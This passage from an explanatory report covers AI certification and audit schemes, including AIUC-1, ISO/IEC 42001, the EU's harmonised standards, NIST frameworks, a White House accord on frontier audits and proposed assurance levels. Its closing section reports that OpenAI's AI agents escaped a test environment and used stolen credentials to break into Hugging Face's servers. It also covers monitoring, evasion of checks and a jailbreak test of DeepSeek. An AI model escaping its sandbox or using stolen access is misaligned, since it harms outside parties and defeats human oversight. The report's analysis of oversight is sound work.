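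BSI also sells the "Operational Controls Audit" for AIUC-1, which assesses a vendor's governance, policies and processes, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI therefore earns money from certifying the organisation, auditing the agent's vendor and assessing the product. The three jobs produce different evidence, so this isn't improper, but BSI has little reason to tell a customer that one of them would be enough.

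### Do security certificates reduce harm?

The best-known figures come from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the British government launched in 2014. It is much simpler than ISO/IEC 27001 and covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access limits and malware protection. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

This doesn't mean that the certificate prevented 92% of claims, because careful organisations are more likely to get one. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 20. If every certified firm is careful, the certified group makes one claim per 1,000. If 40% of the other firms are also careful, the uncertified group makes:

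0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4 claims per 1,000

One is 92% less than 12.4. The certificate would appear to prevent 92% of claims even if it had no effect at all.

That example assumes that careful and careless firms differ greatly and that no careless firm has a certificate. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole figure, but we can't tell from the figure how much it explains. Other evidence also suggests that the controls work. Researchers at Lancaster University tested 200 known vulnerabilities and found that the controls blocked or reduced nearly all of them. The wealth manager St. James's Place required the small firms in its network to get the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. The requirement removes part of the selection problem, but incidents may have fallen for other reasons, such as extra attention from head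 office.

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 is less helpful, because much of it measures financial performance. In 2016 Carol Hsu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the performance of certified firms, while in 2022 Matteo Podrecca and colleagues found that certified American companies became more profitable. Certification could raise profits by winning contracts without reducing break-ins. A better study would compare breaches at similar companies before and after certification, but companies often don't disclose their breaches, and a company with better monitoring may discover more of them.

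A certificate does not guarantee security. The credit bureau Equifax held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2017, when attackers used a known vulnerability that it had failed to patch and stole data on about 147 million people. LastPass, a password manager, had a SOC 2 report when attackers stole backups of its customers' password vaults in 2022. Neither breach proves that the auditors did poor work, because an auditor who samples records can miss one unpatched server, and attackers may get in even where all the sampled controls worked.

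In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of giving customers fabricated evidence and preparing auditors' conclusions in advance. Delve denied misleading its customers and said that independent auditors issued the compliance reports. If the accusation is true, some customers relied on reports whose claims nobody had checked.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has also been worried about the quality of SOC 2 work. The Journal of Accountancy reported guidance to help peer reviewers identify risks in that work, and it has published advice on ethical risks when accountants work with compliance-tool providers. According to CertPro, the AICPA stressed that auditors should adapt their tests to each organisation, and it planned more oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from 1 June 2026. Zeltser had already complained that promises of a "fast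 and easy" audit threatened SOC 2's credibility. AIUC-1 could face the same threat, because vendors choose and pay their auditors under both schemes.

Nobody has published comparable evidence that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or agents with AIUC-1 certificates cause fewer injuries, leaks or other incidents than similar companies or agents without them. Both standards are young, and researchers would struggle to count incidents because AI incident reporting systems still differ in what they record.

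AIUC's insurance could eventually provide some of the missing data, as insurance did for Cyber Essentials. But a policy that only certified agents can get produces no claims from uncertified ones for comparison. AIUC tests each agent after helping the vendor fix its gaps. A simpler step it could take now is to run the tests beforehand too and publish the difference. Customers would then at least know how much the process improves an agent's results on AIUC's own scenarios.

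### A good process and an unsafe model

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can run an excellent process and still release an unsafe model. The supplier of the pharmacy's chatbot might record wrong doses as a risk, test for them, and find a wrong dose in one of every 200 conversations about a child's fever. Its managers might accept that rate because the chatbot tells parents to check the packet. They would have assessed the impact, named the person responsible and documented the decision. An auditor could ask whether they had followed their own criteria, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

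Supporters of process certificates can reply that an auditor can check a process today, while nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that it will never recommend an overdose. A product test covers one version on one date, but a process applies to the next version too. If a parent reports a wrong dose, a certified supplier has to investigate and correct the cause, and the next annual audit can cover how it handled the report. Security's attempts to certify whole products give this reply some support, because the schemes that replaced the Orange Book eventually narrowed their tests to particular features.

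The reply is right about rare failures, new attacks and future versions, but not about faults as common as this one. An assessor who asked the chatbot 3,000 representative questions about fever would expect about 15 dangerous answers, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million (0.995^3000). Software could ask the questions in an afternoon, and a pharmacist could check any answer that exceeded the dose on the packet.

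AIUC-1 shows that a certifier can include tests of this kind, whatever its structural weaknesses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still gives the pharmacy some evidence that the supplier has people who look for faults and are supposed to fix them. Before letting the chatbot advise parents, the pharmacy should also ask for the measured rate of dangerous doses, the model version tested, and the name of whoever ran the test.

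## Standards written for governments: the EU's harmonised standards and NIST's frameworks

Customers decide whether to ask a supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate. A government can give a standard more force by tying it to a law, as the European Union is trying to do for AI. The EU has so far finished one AI standard with legal effect. In the United States, NIST has published much more, but its frameworks are voluntary, and its main AI framework sets no minimum level of safety.

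### The presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, products that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that those products meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

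Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it can show that it followed a cited standard for robustness, an authority that thinks the software falls short has to make the case against it. The company may comply in another way, and must if no standard has been cited, but it then has to work out for itself how robust the law requires the software to be and persuade the authorities that it has done enough.

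A standard becomes law-like in six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation, which can refuse it. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman, but they don't vote or write the text.
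3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to comments in a public enquiry.
4. National members vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the AI Act and the original request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

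If a standard fails the Commission's review, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### "As resilient as possible"

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten topics for the AI standards: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets the requirements). The law leaves much of the work on these topics to the committee, for example on robustness.

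Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but it sets no test or numerical threshold.

The Commission is a little more specific in its request. It asks for robustness specifications and, where applicable, for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The checklist for its final review goes further. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

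JTC 21 is covering accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that take part, so outsiders normally have to wait for the public enquiry to see what a draft requires. For the hiring software, a clause on robustness could take any of these forms:

- The company chooses suitable measures of robustness, tests its software against them and records the results.
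- The company makes harmless changes to 2,000 CVs, such as a different font or a spelling mistake, and reports how often the software reverses its decision.
- The company runs the same test, and the software may reverse its decision on no more than 1% of the CVs.

If the software reverses its decision on 60 of the 2,000 CVs (3%), it satisfies the first two clauses but fails the third. Experts from different industries could probably agree most easily on the first clause, but an auditor could check little more than whether the company followed its own procedure. The third clause gives a clear result for hiring software, but a 1% limit might be far too lax for a system that controls part of a power grid, and the standards have to work for both.

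The second clause seems the most realistic aim for a general standard, because committees for particular industries could add the limits later. The Commission's request allows all three. Its introduction describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which would favour a stated result, but its annex also accepts specifications based on processes or methods.

### Five years to the first standard

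CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission first asked them for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The European Parliament's research service gives the original deadline as April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

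| | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Requested standards ready | April 2025 | First one adopted in July 2026, most still in development that October |
| Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Part of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the standard on quality management, but concluded that its concept of risk and its overall objective were too different from the AI Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to produce its own standard, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity.

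AI is also hard to standardise. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI standards had been slow to emerge because nobody agreed on a definition of AI, and because the technology changes quickly and varies with its use. The first reason explains little of the European delay, since the AI Act supplies a legal definition and the standards were still late. The second fits the difficulty of writing one robustness clause for AI in both hiring and power grids.

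The original timetable was probably unrealistic too. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi cites an early NIST estimate that a computing standard took an average of three years to develop internally and five with an outside standards group. Many of NIST's standards at the time covered things like punch cards and magnetic tape. The Commission initially allowed less than two years for ten topics in AI. JTC 21 finished its first requested standard about three years after the request and five years after its founding, which looks fairly normal compared with NIST's estimate.

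CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a delayed draft skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so companies may have to follow a text with known faults in the meantime. The quality-management standard seems to have gone through the normal process, because its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

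In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the law's dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies have experts on JTC 21, so a direct link would have allowed slow work there to postpone the companies' own obligations. The rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators change the dates again.

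The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to its preamble, late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected, and member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment systems they needed. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

### What EN 18286 covers

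The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, although following it gave no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October.

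EN 18286 covers how a provider governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. The hiring company can use it to show that it meets Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality-management system. It would still have to show by other means that the software is robust. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an assessor can check the company's procedures without finding out how often the software rejects an applicant because of a spelling mistake.

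JTC 21 has finished other documents, but these don't give a presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. The published ones include reports on data governance and environmentally sustainable AI, and a standard for the competence of professional AI ethicists. As of 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it again.

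Security standards are also slow to arrive, despite the field's longer history. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard for it to 18 November 2026. The gap of about 25 months almost exactly matches the one between the adoption of the AI Act and of EN 18286. JTC 21 had a head start, since it was working on AI standards before the AI Act passed. Even so, the similar gaps suggest that the European process is slow, and that the immaturity of AI safety only partly explains the delay in AI standards.

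### Who sits on the committee?

A cited standard has legal effects, but private organisations write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI and that the public can't find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

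The Commission replied that it doesn't hold the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities. According to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. This doesn't settle the complaint, because an "independent" consultant may work for a large AI company, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

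The Commission also pointed out that writing technical standards requires industrial expertise, and that groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses take part with EU funding. The small-business group leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. So these groups have some influence, but they say the length and cost of the work make it hard to contribute.

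The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest can require their disclosure. The Commission argues that this applies only after it cites a standard, and that releasing earlier documents would harm the standards organisations commercially. But once a standard is cited, the public can no longer influence what it requires. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

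### A code in place of standards

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It directs their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

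Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing commits a company to following the code but doesn't prove that it does. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

The code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard, though the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus states that such codes don't grant a presumption of conformity. The code's advantage is that it was ready about a year before the first harmonised standard.

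The code still needs interpretation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on just one part of it, Commitment 8, which covers who manages risk inside a company. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk that a model helps criminals write malware, while the head of the product team owns that risk. A separate risk team could advise and monitor the product team, and internal auditors could check the whole arrangement.

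Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and to have a "healthy risk culture". An auditor can check whether a company has named a risk owner, but will find it harder to judge its culture. The report describes assigning responsibilities as the area most in need of clarification and offers a checklist for it. The checklist came out 15 months after the code, but companies can read it in one place, whereas vendors under the Orange Book had to work out what the book meant from years of separate rulings.

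By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### From the Cybersecurity Framework to the AI framework

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead the development of a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework the next year. It grouped what an organisation should achieve under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, a hospital should find and record the vulnerabilities in its equipment, but the framework doesn't set a deadline for fixing them. The hospital writes one profile of what it achieves now and another of what it wants to achieve, then plans how to get from one to the other.

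NIST built the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 in much the same way, with functions, outcomes and profiles. It is voluntary too. The main difference is that it asks organisations to consider harm to people and society as well as to themselves. The supplier of the pharmacy chatbot could apply its four functions like this:

| Function | What the supplier might do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who is responsible for wrong doses and how much risk is acceptable |
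| Map | Work out who will ask about medicines and what a wrong answer could do to them |
| Measure | Test how often the chatbot recommends too much |
| Manage | Decide whether to release, repair or withdraw it, and watch for new problems |

Like a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the supplier would still decide for itself how many dangerous doses were acceptable, because NIST says its AI framework doesn't prescribe a tolerance for risk. The AI framework may in turn have influenced the Cybersecurity Framework, since NIST added "govern" to the latter in 2024.

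NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, have since produced more specialised documents:

- In January 2025, NIST issued a second draft of guidance on keeping people from misusing powerful models.
- In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- In December 2025, NIST published a draft profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.
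- In 2026, NIST published the drafts on testing and terminology mentioned earlier.

The DeepSeek evaluation shows that CAISI can produce quantitative results. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government that wants American companies to lead has an interest in such a comparison, but a buyer can still use the figures. However, CAISI didn't set a pass mark, so the buyer can't tell from the figures what rate would be acceptable. The 2026 drafts are also mostly about how to measure.

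### Advice from 2022

Before the AI framework came out, two Washington think tanks held five meetings between July and October 2022 for people from government, companies and universities to learn from standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. Narayanan and colleagues wrote up the results for one of the think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

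Participants concluded in the cybersecurity session that standards need small, regular updates because threats change. They learned from workplace safety that a new US federal rule can take 10 to 12 years, and that free compliance help makes rules easier for small firms to follow. More broadly, they advised retesting AI systems as they change, with more rigour where the risk is higher, and having accreditation bodies ensure that certifiers apply standards consistently.

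Narayanan and colleagues also recommended that NIST support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards work. This still looks like some of their best advice, because there is little evidence that AI certificates reduce harm. However, their report summarizes expert discussions, and they didn't test whether its lessons from banks or buildings apply to AI.

### Choi's "un-standards"

NIST used to write stricter documents. The Brooks Act of 1965 assigned it to develop uniform standards for federal computers. Over the next ten years, it spent nearly four-fifths of its Brooks Act budget on standards and published 27, many of them on simple matters such as codes for states and counties. It issued another 97 in the following decade, but its influence faded in the late 1980s, and it has since withdrawn nearly all of them.

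Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argues that NIST learned from this failure and stopped trying to make software practice uniform. Choi calls NIST's newer frameworks on cybersecurity, software development and AI "un-standards" because they avoid concrete measures and outcomes, and because companies can satisfy them in very different ways.

This becomes a practical problem when a law treats a framework as a standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Suppose a clinic took 60 days to fix a known vulnerability, and attackers exploited it on day 50. A judge couldn't use the Cybersecurity Framework to decide whether 60 days was reasonable, because it sets no deadline for fixing vulnerabilities.

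Ohio's legal defence for companies that follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, because both give companies a legal benefit for following a published document. In the EU, however, the Commission must check that a harmonised standard covers the legal requirement before companies can benefit from following it. NIST did not write its framework to decide lawsuits.

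The best reply to Choi is that people use the frameworks because they are flexible. A bank and a water company can both use the Cybersecurity Framework without waiting for NIST to agree on a patching deadline that suits them both. A common structure also helps organisations compare their plans, even if they set different targets. Choi cites research by Scott Shackelford and colleagues, who found that the framework was the dominant one among small and medium-sized businesses. Another legal scholar, Gus Hurwitz, called it the "gold-standard". But the Orange Book's C2 rating was popular too, and wide use doesn't show that the framework prevents breaches.

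Choi concludes from NIST's retreat that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software, and that a central agency is unlikely to find an easy way to decide who is liable. Choi argues that if even NIST gave up on uniform rules, policymakers should look for other mechanisms.

The first conclusion is persuasive for software as a whole. The second relies heavily on NIST's own history, which a lack of resources could also explain. Congress's auditors said in a dozen reports that NIST lacked the money and staff to do its job. Some of its standards also worked well. Most of the federal computing standards still in force concern encryption and other security functions, where engineers can often check a product precisely. For instance, every correct implementation of NIST's standard cipher produces the same output from the same key and message.

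AI safety has few tests as clean as that, but a laboratory can answer some narrow questions, such as how often a chatbot recommends more than the dose on a packet. A standard could set limits for those without defining safe AI in general. The EU's robustness standard will be a harder test of Choi's view, because JTC 21 has to write it for every kind of high-risk system at once.

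## Independent audits of frontier developers

The EU's code of practice and NIST's AI framework leave many decisions about risk to companies, but outsiders could still check whether a company does what it says. On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised President Trump that they would hire someone to do this. They made the promise in a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new term for AI. Duball calls the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

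### Four layers of control

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
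2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's code, are not among the six. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

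The board committee is useful because the directors might never hear about problems if an auditor reported only to the managers who run the controls.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the companies had just promised to arrange more or less that. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

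The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a timetable for technical controls |
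| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards of its own for the controls and, if possible, convened the board committee to check compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The order of the steps is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. In January, the auditor could wait for the standards, or help write them and later judge the company's work against them.

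### One promise, two audits

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope and write a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A developer might also dispute a serious finding and press the evaluator to soften it.

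Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both claim that their staff review every alert from the software that monitors their models. At both companies, staff miss 2% of the alerts about the public chatbot, and nobody reviews alerts about an internal coding agent that has access to the company's servers.

Alder hires the consultancy that designed its alert system. The consultants spend three weeks on the chatbot, check 20 alerts, and don't look at the coding agent. The chance that staff reviewed all 20 alerts is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the consultants will probably report no problems.

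Birch hires an audit firm that does no other work for it. The auditors spend six months there, ask for a list of every model in use, and check 300 alerts about the chatbot. If 2% of alerts went unreviewed, they have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.98^300) of finding at least one of them. They also discover that nobody is monitoring the coding agent.

Both companies can say they have kept their promise, but Birch has the worse report, and a customer who compared only the auditors' conclusions would choose Alder. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to buy the weaker audit.

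Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman could probably meet these rules more easily than a new competitor could. But Desai also says that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system, and that the process must be affordable for smaller developers.

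### How other auditors handle this

Accountants and security assessors have rules against much of what Alder did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with current practice in AI. It defines a frontier audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep access to non-public information, and concludes that such audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

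| Safeguard | Financial and security auditing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Licences for accountants and accreditation for firms that certify management systems | No accreditation programme for frontier auditors |
| Independence | Limits on owning shares in a client, advising it or depending on it for income | A voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes disclosure of conflicts |
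| Stated criteria | Accounting rules, the SOC 2 criteria and ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies' own policies, some laws and the EU's code, but no accepted set of detailed criteria |
| Quality review | Inspections by a public oversight board, or peer review | No equivalent body |
| Liability | Lawsuits, fines and loss of credentials | Mostly the terms of private contracts |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Congress created it after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues use Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients and so can't easily afford to lose one.

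Auditors of frontier AI have very few large clients to choose from. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist firm that audited only the six signatories, and charged them equally, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above both limits. A large accounting firm could easily stay below them, but it would probably have to bring in specialists to test the models, and many of those specialists own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

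The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the audit's result, but that an auditor may still go easy on a client to get next year's contract. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the companies' deadline for hiring them.

Liability can discourage useful audits as well as careless ones. An evaluation group with a small budget might refuse to examine the riskiest models if a developer could sue it over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

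### AVERI's four levels

The customers of Alder and Birch would benefit if each report stated how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's programming interface, plus some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
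| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to models' internals, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

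An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the team repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. Both auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-4 auditor doesn't make that assumption and borrows methods from arms-control verification, because governments may one day want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

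The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors". An auditor makes one by being right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. They describe four kinds:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company, as Alder's consultants did.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
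- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but the files containing the model's weights are easy to steal.

For this reason, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the first AAL-1 audits include a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027.

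The accord doesn't specify a level, so an AAL-1 audit would satisfy it. The six signatories are large enough that they could easily afford AAL-2. They are more likely to object to the access it requires than to its price, and they might struggle to find enough qualified people.

Naming the level in each report would be an easy improvement, but experience in information security suggests two problems. Buyers can misread levels, as they might with the Common Criteria certificates for a Juniper switch and a French passport chip. There may also be little demand for the highest levels. Only four Orange Book evaluations reached A1, and nobody has shown that customers would pay for AAL-3. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI or could profit from more assessments, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1. The levels may still be sound, but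 developers and regulators should test them before adopting them.

### Licences for auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation, such as graduate students, could still do limited technical work like helping with tests. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could revoke their credentials. Governments would approve its standards and could require audits before buying AI for health or defence.

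An oversight body with powers like these would need legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called that bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

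A licence would keep out people who know nothing about AI or auditing. But it wouldn't have prevented Alder's audit, since the consultants who designed the alert system may have been very well qualified. The problems were the audit's narrow scope and the consultants' interest in the result. A licensing exam written in 2026 could also exclude people with better methods in 2028. Enforced rules on conflicts of interest and scope would do more for Alder's customers than a licence alone.

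The British government has treated auditing partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of less than £2 million each. The government thought their contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if it removed barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

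Independent assessors are a relatively small part of that market, which also includes companies that check their own systems. The roadmap sets out government support for them, on the grounds that they can verify claims independently and help firms that lack the skills to do so. The government that published it has since left office. The growth figures don't measure quality, so if Alder and Birch were British, both Alder's consultants and Birch's auditors would count towards the total.

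### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

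On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

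The researchers denied this a week later in an open letter to several of OpenAI's safety bodies (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the two positions. Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged it to keep its promise to allow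 outside safety monitors into the company.

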